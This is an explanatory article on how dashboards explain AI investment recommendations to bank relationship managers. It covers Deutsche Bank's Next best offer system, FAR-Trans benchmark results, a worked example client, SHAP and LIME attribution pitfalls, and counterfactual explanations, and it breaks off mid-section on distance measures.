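# Explaining AI investment recommendations to relationship managers: how dashboards give reasons and when those reasons are adequate

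## How an AI recommendation reaches a relationship manager

Private banks and wealth managers use artificial intelligence to recommend changes to their clients' portfolios. A recommendation is a specific action for a particular client, such as selling one bond and buying a fund. It often goes first to a relationship manager, the bank employee who looks after the client's investments and decides whether to pass the recommendation on. The manager reads it on a dashboard, which may also show reasons for it in a sentence, a chart or a list of warnings.

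Relationship managers need the dashboard's reasons to judge whether a recommendation is right, and they also use them when talking to clients. A reason can persuade a client but mislead the manager, because it may be true of the fund without being why the software picked it. The main difficulties in explaining AI recommendations to managers are determining how often this happens and how much it matters.

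The manager's role in the bank adds to the difficulty. When Deutsche Bank (2024) announced a new structure for its very wealthy clients in Germany, it described relationship managers as the direct contacts for the whole client relationship, with a separate team of capital market experts alongside them. In such a structure, the manager probably knows the client better than anyone else in the bank, but may not be the bank's best judge of a bond and may know little about how the software works.

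### From client data to the manager's decision

A recommendation starts with data on the client's holdings, past trades, investment capacity and risk tolerance. One public example of the data banks store is *FAR-Trans* (Sanz-Cruzado, Droukas and McCreadie, 2024), which contains anonymised records of 29,090 customers of a large European financial institution, including their trades between January 2018 and November 2022. The institution uses a 25-question questionnaire to sort customers into four risk profiles (conservative, income, balanced and aggressive). For the 7,141 customers who had not filled it in, roughly a quarter of the total, an automated procedure estimated the profile from other information, such as an estimate of yearly salary. When a manager's screen displays "this fund matches the client's risk profile", the profile may therefore have been estimated without the client's answers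 to the questionnaire.

Next comes a trigger, an event or threshold that draws attention to a particular holding. A rating agency downgrades a bond, for example, or one holding grows past a set share of the portfolio. The system then collects candidate products to put in its place, and a ranking orders them by some score. A suitability filter removes products that the bank may not recommend to this client. Suitability is the legal requirement that advice fit the client's objectives, finances, knowledge and tolerance for risk. Designers can put the filter before the ranking or after it. (Researchers who build recommender systems also speak of ranking assets by their "suitability", in a looser sense. A product can come first in such a ranking and still fail the legal test.)

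The remaining proposals appear on the manager's screen. The manager passes each one to the client, with or without changes, or drops it. The client then accepts or refuses, and the bank can add that reaction to the data used for the next recommendation.

Each step narrows the options, so no single step explains the recommendation on its own. The trigger explains why the manager hears about a particular bond today. The ranking explains why one fund is listed above another, while the choice of candidates and the filter explain why some funds never appear. A dashboard with room for only one sentence of explanation can describe any of these steps, and the manager cannot always tell from the wording which one it is.

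### Rules, learned scores, comparable clients and optimisers

Banks can build these steps from different kinds of computation. The simplest is a rule written by a person, such as "if a rating agency downgrades a bond, show a warning." The same facts always produce the same result, and anyone with access to the rule can see why.

A learned score is a number that a model computes with settings fitted to past data. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues trained several such models to estimate an asset's return over the following six months. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were indicators that traders calculate from past prices, such as average price, volatility (how much the price swings) and momentum (how far the price has moved over a set period). The fitting procedure, rather than a person, set the weight of each indicator. These models used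 no information about the client, so the asset with the highest predicted return was the same for everyone.

Collaborative filtering suggests assets that comparable clients hold, on the assumption that similar customers invest in similar assets. In the version called user-based nearest neighbours, the software compares each customer's past purchases with the client's, selects the closest matches, and ranks highly the assets that these neighbours own and the client does not. If a client owns funds P and Q, and most of her neighbours own P, Q and R, fund R moves up her list. The calculation does not include a forecast of R's price or an analysis of what R invests in.

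A portfolio optimiser assesses the holdings together. It searches for the mix that does best on a stated objective, such as the lowest risk for a given expected return, within limits such as a maximum share for any one company. It may select a fund that looks dull by itself because the fund tends to hold its value when the rest of the portfolio falls. Such tools are not new in private banking. A 2017 press release from the software vendor swissQuant, *Deutsche Bank (Switzerland) Ltd Upscales Wealth Management with Innovative Mobile Advisory Solution*, described a platform on which client advisers could simulate investment proposals under several optimisation criteria, with risk calculations and regulatory checks alongside.

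Designers also combine these methods. *Investors Are (Not) Always Right* (Sanz-Cruzado, McCreadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system by Swezey and Charron that starts with collaborative filtering and then reorders the results using weights from a portfolio optimisation. In such a system, "clients like yours own this fund" and "this fund balances your client's portfolio" would each explain part of the recommendation. If a system used only one of the two methods, one of those sentences would describe a calculation the system never made, even if the sentence was true of the fund.

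### Deutsche Bank's Next best offer

Deutsche Bank's March 2022 article *How AI is changing banking* describes a working system called Next best offer. Its algorithms continuously examine wealth management clients' portfolios for risks. If a rating agency downgrades a bond, an analyst issues a sell recommendation or one region takes up too much of the portfolio, the adviser (the article's word for the relationship manager) receives a warning and a recommendation for a product that would reduce the client's risk.

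The algorithm takes that product from the portfolios of comparable clients. Kirsten Bremke, who had the original idea and manages the project, says the team chose this approach after much thought and testing because clients prefer products that comparable people already own and are "most likely to switch" to those. Switching costs money, so the algorithm proposes a switch only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Advisers then decide whether to pass the proposal on, since in Bremke's view they know the clients best. She and Max Mindt, a data scientist on the project, use clients' reactions to the suggestions to train the model further.

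The design serves both the client's financial interests, through the warning and the cost check, and the bank's need for a proposal the client will accept, through the source of the replacement. A bank can defend both aims, because a proposal that the client rejects leaves the risky bond in the portfolio. But retraining may favor acceptance, because clients react to a proposal fairly soon, while the effect of a switch on a portfolio takes much longer to show. A model that learns from reactions will probably get better at proposing what clients accept, but may or may not get better at proposing what helps them. The article does not specify which reactions count, so applying this to Deutsche Bank's system is a guess.

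The article also omits several details a manager would want, including what makes two clients comparable and how the bank estimates the benefit of a switch. It doesn't describe the adviser's full screen either. Advisers may have seen the role of comparable clients stated plainly, and the bank was willing to publish it, so these omissions don't show that the bank hid it from them.

At the time of the article, Deutsche Bank used the system in Germany and planned to introduce it in Italy, Spain and Asia. It is unclear whether it did. *Private Bank Investor Deep Dive 2025* (de Sanctis, 2025), a November 2025 presentation by the head of the bank's private banking division, sets out the division's plans for AI without mentioning Next best offer. De Sanctis described analytics that anticipate clients' needs and increase the number of clients with several products. He also described a voice agent,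 an "AI banking butler", that would begin with customer assistance and that he wants to provide advice and investment solutions within three years. An investor presentation need not list every tool that advisers use, so the omission is weak evidence that the bank dropped the system. De Sanctis also plans to hire about 250 bankers in wealth management, which suggests that the bank does not expect software to replace relationship managers in that business soon.

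### What clients buy and what earns them money

Bremke's account raises a question that applies beyond one bank. If a system recommends what comparable clients own because clients are most likely to accept it, is the recommendation also good for them?

It is reasonable to consider whether clients are likely to accept a recommendation. *Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations* (2025) argues that maximising expected profit is not enough if people are unlikely to follow the advice. Past purchases may also reveal needs and preferences that no questionnaire captured. And if clients were generally good investors, a system that predicted their purchases well would also lead them to profitable assets.

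Sanz-Cruzado, McCreadie and colleagues tested that last assumption on the FAR-Trans records. They compared twelve recommendation methods at 61 dates, two weeks apart, from August 2019 to November 2021. At each date they trained the methods on earlier data only, used each one to produce a ranked list of assets for every customer, and looked at what happened to the top ten over the next six months. They scored each list in two ways.

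One score, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), measures how well the list predicts what the customer goes on to buy. An asset at position j on the list contributes 1 / log₂(j + 1) if the customer buys it and nothing otherwise, so a purchase counts 1 in first place, a half in third and a third in seventh. Dividing the total by the highest total the customer's purchases would allow gives a number between 0 and 1. The other score is the average return on the ten assets, which the researchers converted into a monthly return. The table gives results for some of the methods, with volatility added.

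| Method | What it uses | Prediction of purchases (nDCG) | Monthly return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Nothing | 0.011 | 0.71% | 0.27 |
| Random forest | Past prices | 0.024 | 2.59% | 0.61 |
| Popularity | Number of past purchases by all customers | 0.271 | 0.06% | 0.44 |
| LightGCN | Network of customers and the assets they bought | 0.340 | 0.04% | 0.50 |
| Similar risk profile | Questionnaire answers of similar customers | 0.272 | 0.26% | 0.46 |
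| Nearest neighbours | Purchases of similar customers | 0.160 | 1.19% | 0.43 |
| Market average | All assets equally | – | 0.79% | 0.29 |

Each method did well at the task it was designed for. LightGCN, a neural network that works on the links between customers and assets, was the best at predicting purchases, but its recommendations earned almost nothing. The random forest's recommendations earned more than three times the market average, though it was barely better than chance at predicting what customers would buy. Across about 1.5 million combinations of customer, method and date, the correlation between the scores for predicting purchases and for returns was −0.13.

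That correlation is statistically significant but weak, as differences in one score account for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The researchers prove that the two kinds of score are independent over all possible customers and rankings, so any link has to come from how real customers and methods behave. This is good evidence that measuring how accurately a method predicts purchases is no substitute for measuring profit. It is much weaker evidence that better prediction causes losses, a possibility the researchers raise.

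Their explanation is that these customers were not especially good investors. Customers earned an average of 0.18% a month, less than the market's return, which the manuscript gives as 0.43% in this comparison and 0.79% in the comparison of methods. The medians were much closer, at 0.136% for customers and 0.143% for assets. Timing also mattered. Customers lost up to 6% a month during the Covid-19 crash, while the market lost at most 3%, but they did better than the market between June 2020 and January 2021.

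Of the methods in the table, nearest neighbours is the closest to taking products "from the portfolios of comparable customers". It beat the market average, but the method that matched customers by their questionnaire answers did not. The result can therefore depend considerably on how "comparable" is defined, and a manager who reads "clients like yours hold this fund" would want to know in what respect the clients are alike. The result for nearest neighbours needs some caution, since the researchers chose each method's settings to give the highest return at three dates, two of which fall within the test period.

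The assets that the random forest picked had high returns but were about twice as volatile as the market, and those picked by a simpler price model (linear regression) were even more volatile. Many of them would presumably fail a suitability filter for a conservative client. A six-month return is therefore an incomplete measure of what is good for a client, and it provides little direct evidence about a system like Next best offer, whose stated purpose is to reduce risk.

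The customers in the data also differ from private banking clients. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues report that 18,610 of the 29,090 customers had less than €60,000 with the bank in investments, deposits and insurance products. More than half made three trades or fewer in almost five years, and a dozen assets accounted for over half of all trades. The records show what customers bought but not how they responded to a proposal from someone they trusted. Wealthy clients with a relationship manager may choose better investments or just follow the manager's suggestions.

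More recent work suggests that the gap depends partly on whose purchases a system copies. Unno, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expert-Following Strategies in Financial Asset Recommendation*, recommended what the investors with the highest past returns had bought, giving more weight to the purchases of the more successful. On real transaction histories, this improved both the return and the match with clients' preferences compared with a market-average baseline. *Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations* instead gives a language model both the client's transactions and market prices. Some rival methods earned more, but its system scored higher on a joint measure that counts a recommendation as successful only if the client bought the asset and the asset gained value over the next 180 days.

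*One Basket, Many Experts* (2026) treats return and relevance to the client as separate aims, and also examines whether a gain remains after trading costs in portfolios of ordinary customers' size. Its tests cover 92 listed shares from FAR-Trans that attracted about 62% of all buy orders. A designer still has to decide how to trade off return against relevance, and that decision is part of the reason a particular fund appears on the screen.

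### What a manager may mean by "why"

A manager who asks "why?" about a recommendation may want to know why the system produced it. That answer describes the trigger that fired, the candidates, the scores and their weights, and the filter. She may instead want to know why the proposal is good for this client, which depends on the client's goals, finances and tolerance for risk. Or she may want to know why the investment should do well, which requires an argument about interest rates, company earnings or other influences on the price.

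The FAR-Trans methods show how much the answers to these three questions can differ. LightGCN puts an asset at the top of a list because of a pattern in who bought what. That pattern fully explains why the system recommended the asset, but not whether the asset will do well or why it suits this client. The random forest uses past prices to forecast how the asset will perform, though a forecast is not yet an argument that a manager could repeat to a client. The model also can't explain why the asset suits this client, because it receives no information about her.

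A manager can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. "This fund lowers your client's risk" explains why the client might want the fund. If the dashboard shows that sentence under the heading "Why this recommendation?", the manager may believe that the system compared the available funds and chose the one that lowered risk the most.

The displayed reason is the text or graphic the dashboard presents to justify a recommendation. The actual basis is the set of inputs, rules and objectives that caused the system to produce that recommendation rather than another. Faithfulness is how closely the displayed reason matches the actual basis. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the displayed reason, whether or not it is faithful.

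Faithfulness is also different from truth. "Lowers your client's risk" may be a true description of a fund without being the reason the system recommended it. A system might also rank a fund first because of a wrong entry in the client's file. A screen that displayed that entry as the reason would be faithful, and the manager would have a good chance of spotting the mistake. A sensible remark about diversification would be more plausible but less useful to her, because it would hide the error.

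The words "rather than another" in the definition of the actual basis matter because a recommendation is always chosen over alternatives, such as doing nothing, acting next month, or a different fund. A reason can explain why the recommendation was chosen over one alternative without explaining why it was chosen over the others.

### An invented client with one bond and two funds

Suppose a client owns a bond that has run into trouble. Her bank's system checks three conditions, each of which counts 1 if it is true and 0 if it is not. D stands for a downgrade by a rating agency, C for concentration (the bond makes up too large a share of her portfolio) and V for volatility. An alert score decides whether the system tells her relationship manager to act on the bond:

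alert score = 20D + 10C + 10V + 20DC

The last term multiplies D by C, so it adds 20 points only when the bond is both downgraded and over-concentrated. This reflects the greater damage a downgrade does when a client has a lot of money in the bond. All three conditions are true here, so the score is 20 + 10 + 10 + 20 = 60. A score of 50 or more triggers an alert, so the manager gets one.

The system then ranks the products on offer as replacements for the bond. Each product's replacement score is the sum of its risk-reduction points, for how much it would lower the client's risk, and its acceptance points, for how likely she is to accept it.

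| | Risk-reduction points | Acceptance points | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund B | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Fund E | 50 | 15 | 65 |

Although the tool is meant to reduce risk, its score includes acceptance points, an idea familiar from commerce. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a systematic review, lists measures of the revenue or profit a seller makes from recommended products, including one that uses the probability that the user will accept the recommendation. The invented bank's score, by contrast, has no term for the bank's profit, and its acceptance points reflect only the client's likely answer.

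Fund B ranks first, and the manager's screen shows "Fund B lowers this client's risk". This statement is true, and it is plausible because the alert concerned a risky bond and a fund that lowers risk sounds like the natural remedy. It is also arguably faithful, since 40 of Fund B's 70 points come from risk reduction.

However, Fund E would lower the client's risk more, and it leads by 10 points on risk reduction alone. Fund B comes first by 5 points overall because it has 15 more acceptance points. If the manager wants to know why the system recommends Fund B over Fund E, the displayed reason misleads her.

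Fund B may still be good advice. If the client would refuse Fund E and keep her bond, Fund B will do more to lower her risk, and a manager who knew both scores might well choose it for that reason. The manager might instead decide that she can explain Fund E to the client and persuade her, in which case her own estimate of the client's likely answer should replace the system's. But she can't tell from the sentence on the screen that she has this choice.

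## Bar charts that divide a score among its inputs

A dashboard can show a bar chart instead of a sentence such as "Fund B lowers this client's risk". The chart divides the model's score among its inputs, using one of a group of methods called feature attribution. Bars extend to the right for inputs that raised the score and to the left for those that lowered it, and longer bars mean larger effects. A manager can read the chart in seconds, and its numbers come from calculations on the model rather than from someone's description of it.

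The effect of one input on a score often depends on the others. In the invented client's alert score, a downgrade adds 20 points if the bond is a small part of the portfolio and 40 if it is a large part. The extra 20 points depend on both the downgrade and the concentration, so a chart with a separate bar for each has to divide them by some convention.

### Averaging over every order

The most common convention is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost or gain among the players responsible for it. The software starts from a baseline, or reference case, changes the inputs one at a time to the client's values, and records how far the score moves at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the changes for each input.

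With n inputs, the bar for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of inputs that already have the client's values, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the resulting score. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the amount input i then adds to the score. The sum is over every set S that does not contain i.

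The baseline is a client whose bond has none of the three problems, so D = C = V = 0 and the score is 0. The three problems can be added in six orders, and volatility adds 10 in all of them. In three orders the downgrade comes before the concentration, so the downgrade adds 20 and the concentration then adds 30. In the other three the concentration comes first and adds 10, and the downgrade then adds 40. The averages are 30 for the downgrade, 20 for concentration and 10 for volatility, which sum to the client's score of 60. The 20 points that depend on both the downgrade and the concentration are split equally between them.

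Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the main argument for dividing a score this way in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that only Shapley values have three desirable properties together: the bars add up to the right total, an absent input gets no bar, and an input's bar never shrinks when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But their result assumes that v(S) has already been defined. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) pointed out that developers define v(S) in several ways, depending on what they substitute for the inputs outside S. The resulting charts can look very different even though they all show Shapley values.

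### How the baseline changes the chart

Suppose the bank's software compares the client with someone whose bond makes up too large a share of the portfolio but has no other problem. That baseline scores 10. Concentration is the same in both cases, so its bar disappears, even though the model and the client haven't changed. The downgrade now adds 40 in every order and volatility still adds 10, which together account for the 50-point gap between the two clients.

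A manager could easily draw a wrong conclusion from either chart. From the first, she might think that concentration adds 20 points and that selling part of the holding would lower the score to 40. It would fall to 30, because the extra points for a bond that is both downgraded and concentrated would also be removed. From the second, she might tell the client that the size of the holding has nothing to do with the alert, when there would be no alert without the concentration.

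Both charts are correct, but they compare the client with different baselines. One shows why she scores higher than a client with no warning signs, and the other shows why she scores higher than other clients with concentrated holdings. The manager can't tell which comparison a chart makes unless the screen names the baseline.

The software often averages over many reference clients. If half of them had no problems and half had only a concentrated bond, the average score would be 5, and the bars measured from it would be 35, 10 and 10. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) compares such choices of reference on simple functions and finds that a single reference case is perhaps the easiest to understand, but someone still has to decide which case to use.

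The designer also chooses which output to divide. A model that estimates a probability can report the probability itself, its log-odds (the same information on a different scale) or a yes/no decision. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the bars for these outputs can differ in sign and in which input comes first. The invented client shows how. Her manager may care less about the score of 60 than about why it reached the threshold of 50. If the software divides the alert itself, counted as 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't, the bars change again:

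| What the chart divides | Baseline client | Downgrade | Concentration | Volatility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert score | No problems | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Alert score | Concentrated bond only | 40 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Alert, yes or no | No problems | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Alert, yes or no | Concentrated bond only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Volatility is left out because the alert would have fired without it. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), which deals with a simple kind of neural network, raises the related objection that the usual baselines don't let a designer measure contributions relative to a chosen value of the score. This matters when a decision depends on that value.

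### SHAP and LIME

The full Shapley calculation is easy with three inputs, which have eight combinations, but 20 inputs have more than a million. Most models also can't produce a score when some inputs are missing, so the software has to substitute values for them.

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, scores a partial set of inputs by the model's expected average output when only those inputs are known. The bars then add up to the difference between the output for this client and the average output for a reference group. To save time, a version called Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression's coefficients equal to Shapley values.

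*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, an older method that works differently. LIME creates many altered copies of the client's data and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the client. The bars are the simple model's coefficients, so they describe how the score changes for data close to this client's.

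For the invented client, suppose LIME gives almost all the weight to copies that differ from her in just one condition. Its bars would be about 40 for the downgrade, 30 for concentration and 10 for volatility. Each bar shows how much the score would fall if that condition alone went away, which is what the manager wrongly tried to read from the Shapley chart. However, the bars sum to 80, so the fitted line needs a constant of −20 to match her score of 60. A manager who expects the bars to add up to the score will be confused.

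LIME's random copies also make its bars vary more from run to run. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a 2025 survey, lists this variation among the method's known problems. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which tested the effect of sorting numerical inputs such as age into bands, LIME's bars for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. A bank could make the chart repeatable by using the same random copies every time, but that would only hide the variation from the manager.

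### Inputs that move together

A real bond model would probably use the bond's rating, its yield and its duration (how strongly its price reacts to interest rates). Lower-rated bonds usually pay higher yields, and longer-duration bonds often do too. Because the inputs are related, it is hard to decide what value to substitute for one that the calculation treats as unknown.

The interventional version of SHAP fills in values from the reference group regardless of the known inputs. The conditional version fills in values that usually occur with the known inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, notes that the two agree only if the inputs are independent of each other.

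Suppose half the bonds in the reference group have a low rating and a high yield, and the other half have a high rating and a low yield. A model gives 40 points for a low rating and ignores yield, so the average score is 20 and a low-rated bond scores 20 above average. For that bond, the interventional version gives rating a bar of 20 and yield a bar of 0. In the conditional version, knowing the yield is enough to know the rating, so whichever input is considered first gets all 20 points. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a bar of 10, so the manager would see a bar for yield even though the model never used it.

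Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing on real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of its ten inputs, but the conditional version still gave bars to the other seven. They also showed that a simple form of the conditional version gives all ten inputs equal bars if every value in a patient's record is unique in the data, regardless of how the model uses those inputs.

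The interventional version avoids this, but it separates rating from yield by running the model on bonds that don't exist, such as a top-rated bond that yields as much as one from a company close to default. The model has learned nothing about such bonds, so its output for them may be meaningless.

The interventional version is better for a manager who wants to know what the system used, because it is closer to the actual basis for the score. The conditional version suits questions such as whether scores vary with a client's age even though age is not an input, which could interest a compliance officer more than a manager.

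Neither version solves the problem of near-duplicate inputs. A bank's model might use ratings from two agencies that almost always agree. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that, as two inputs become copies of each other, their Shapley values need not approach what a single combined input would receive. Even an equal split can mislead, because two rating bars of 10 each would rank below a volatility bar of 15, although the ratings together matter more.

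Correlated inputs can also make the model itself unstable, since one training run may rely mainly on rating and the next on yield. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, proves that if equally good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, no method can rank all the inputs, match each model and keep the same ranking after retraining. In its survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging the bars over at least 25 separately trained models reduced reversals to below 1%, though interchangeable inputs then tie.

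The rankings measure importance across a whole dataset, so the 68% is not an error rate for one client's chart. Averaged bars describe a collection of models, so they match the actual basis for a recommendation only if the bank also uses that collection to make its recommendations.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often different attribution methods conflict. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, 22 of whom said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction. Of the 25, 21 had often seen the results disagree. It bothered the data scientists when methods named different top inputs, ranked them differently or disagreed on whether an input raised or lowered the score, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods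 use different scales.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. One, German Credit, has 20 inputs for each of 1,000 loan applicants, and another has seven inputs for each criminal defendant. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit. Compared with logistic regression, a simpler model, neural networks showed similar or stronger disagreement.

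In a final study, 25 researchers and practitioners (24 elsewhere in the paper) looked at pairs of charts for the same prediction. In 68% of their answers, they judged that the charts mostly or completely disagreed. The paper also reports that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or gave no way to resolve disagreements, but that figure covers only the 14 people who had faced such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no solution.

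These participants could at least see that the charts conflicted. A relationship manager usually sees one chart, from a method someone else chose, and has no reason to suspect that another method would have ranked a different input first.

Later work explains the disagreement more favourably. Sarpong and Commey argue that the methods conflict because they calculate different quantities, so it usually makes no sense to ask which one is correct without first specifying the question. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this view, since some pairs of methods consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed, which random error would not produce. *XALIGN* (2026), which also used the German Credit data, found that LIME and two versions of SHAP showed similar patterns for several important inputs, such as the size and length of the loan. It treats agreement as evidence that a pattern does not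 come from one technique, but not as proof that the model has learned something true.

Changing the model can also reduce disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the aims of training. This could help a bank explain its model consistently, but explanations that agree can still leave the manager's question unanswered.

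### What the bars reveal about nearby cases

People often use bars to predict how a model would respond to a change in an input. A manager who sees a positive bar for yield may assume that a slightly higher yield would raise the alert score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this inference can fail completely.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its bars add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, in a model where the inputs don't affect each other, each input gets the bar it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

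A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose it scores clients by the share of their portfolio in a single bond. It gives this client, whose share is 30%, a score of 60, and its average over all clients is 40. Completeness requires the bar to be 20, the difference between the two. But the score could be either rising or falling at 30%, as long as the scores at other shares keep the average at 40. The bar is 20 in both cases, so the manager can't tell from it whether a slightly larger share would raise or lower the score.

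The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose someone uses only the bars to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near a client. Sensitivity is the rate of correct answers they can guarantee when one behaviour is the true one, and specificity is the rate they can guarantee for the other. The researchers prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the bars and flipped a coin would do just as well, with 0.5 for each.

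This is a worst-case result, because the guarantee has to hold for every model the bank might have. The theorem also assumes that the models can be very flexible and that the baseline includes cases some distance from the client. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most methods recover the behaviour correctly. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show how often the bars mislead people about the models banks actually train.

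Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the bars could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. They used five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and took 20 examples, checking each input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably, and no method did well on the images.

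A Shapley value correctly divides the gap between a client's score and a baseline among the inputs. It was never meant to predict the effect of a small change, but users who read the chart that way can still be misled. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the outcome. A user could make the same mistake with the invented client, whose chart has no bar for concentration.

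Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. This takes about 20,000 runs in one of their examples with ten inputs. The invented alert score would need only eight runs.

### Better bars

Banks could use models built from decision trees for scores like these. For such models, a version of SHAP called TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to calculate the values exactly, without the noise from sampling. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP also takes less computation than LIME, and found SHAP more stable than LIME in its own tests. TreeSHAP still requires a choice of reference group, however. Sundararajan and Najmi also found its assumptions about its inputs unclear, and had to ask Lundberg by email what they were.

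Grouping inputs solves some of the problems caused by correlation and interaction. If the chart treats the downgrade and the concentration as one input, that input gets 50 points, volatility gets 10, and no shared amount is left to split. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows theoretically that bars for groups can represent some very simple functions of correlated inputs that bars for single inputs can't. A bank could show one bar for "credit quality" instead of separate bars for ratings and yield. The manager would lose some detail, but some of that detail came from the method used to divide the score.

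*GRANITE* (2026) tries to divide the data into regions where interactions and correlations have little influence, so that different methods give similar bars. The alert score can be split this way because a downgrade always adds 20 points for clients without a concentrated bond and 40 for clients with one. A manager would probably find those two statements easier to use than an averaged bar of 30.

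The simplest improvement is to state the baseline and choose it to fit the manager's question. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proposes sorting past cases into clusters and using one cluster as the baseline. For a choice between two products, the baseline can be the other product. Measured from zero, Fund B's bars are 40 for risk reduction and 30 for acceptance. Measured from Fund E, they are −10 and +15, so the manager can see that acceptance decided the choice.

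It is unclear, though, how much the choice of version matters to people reading the charts. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The cases concerned fraud, credit and other risks, not investments, and the screen layout stayed the same throughout.

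No version reliably made participants more accurate than they were without an explanation. Three versions, including the conditional one, raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50 to 60%. The version with a baseline of all zeros did best on one common test of faithfulness, which removes the most important inputs first and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Participants were least likely to call that version clear, so a bank that chose its charts by asking managers which ones they liked could end up with less faithful ones.

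## Explanations by changed conditions, binding limits and comparable clients

The invented client's alert would remain even if the bond's price settled down, because her score without the volatility would be 50, which is still enough for an alert. Her manager might expect otherwise after seeing a bar chart of the score with a bar of 10 for volatility. To learn what would change the system's advice, the manager needs a description of a different case and the advice the system would give in it.

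### The smallest change that removes the alert

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the output. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000.

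To find a counterfactual, the software searches for a case that is as close as possible to the client's but gets a different output. Every input that the explanation doesn't mention stays the same. The invented alert has only three conditions, so the software can remove each one in turn:

| Condition removed | Alert score | Alert (50 or more)? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | Yes |
| Downgrade | 20 | No |
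| Concentration | 30 | No |
| Volatility | 50 | Yes |

The screen could therefore show either "there would be no alert if the agency had not downgraded the bond" or "there would be no alert if the bond were a smaller part of the portfolio". Both statements are faithful, since they come from running the model. Unlike Shapley bars, they don't need a convention for dividing the 20 points that depend on both conditions. But each is incomplete, and a manager who saw only the first might not realise that the size of the holding mattered.

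A counterfactual also describes the system rather than the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. It may be true that she wouldn't trust him if he had another star sign, and that would explain her trust without justifying it. Similarly, the first statement about the alert doesn't show that the bond was safe before the downgrade.

### Choosing which change to show

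If the manager is looking for something to do, the statement about concentration is more useful to her, because the client can sell part of the bond but nobody at the bank can reverse a downgrade. The statement even suggests keeping some of the bond and selling the rest, as an alternative to the system's proposal.

Describing a change that nobody can make can still explain why the alert appeared today, but it serves the same purpose as an ordinary statement of the cause. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared explanations by changed conditions with statements of the cause for automated homes, with 17 participants whom the researchers knew personally or through contacts. When nobody could change any of the relevant conditions, the two explanations differed only in wording.

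Even a possible change may not correspond to one clear action. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) discuss this problem for loans in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. An applicant who needs a higher income can change jobs or wait for a raise, but changing jobs also resets his length of employment, which may count against him. The invented client could lower her concentration by selling part of the bond or bringing in new money. She could also move the bond to another bank, which would remove the alert without reducing her risk.

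It is also often unclear which change is the smallest. With numerical inputs, software commonly adds up the changes after dividing each one by the range of that input:

distance = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

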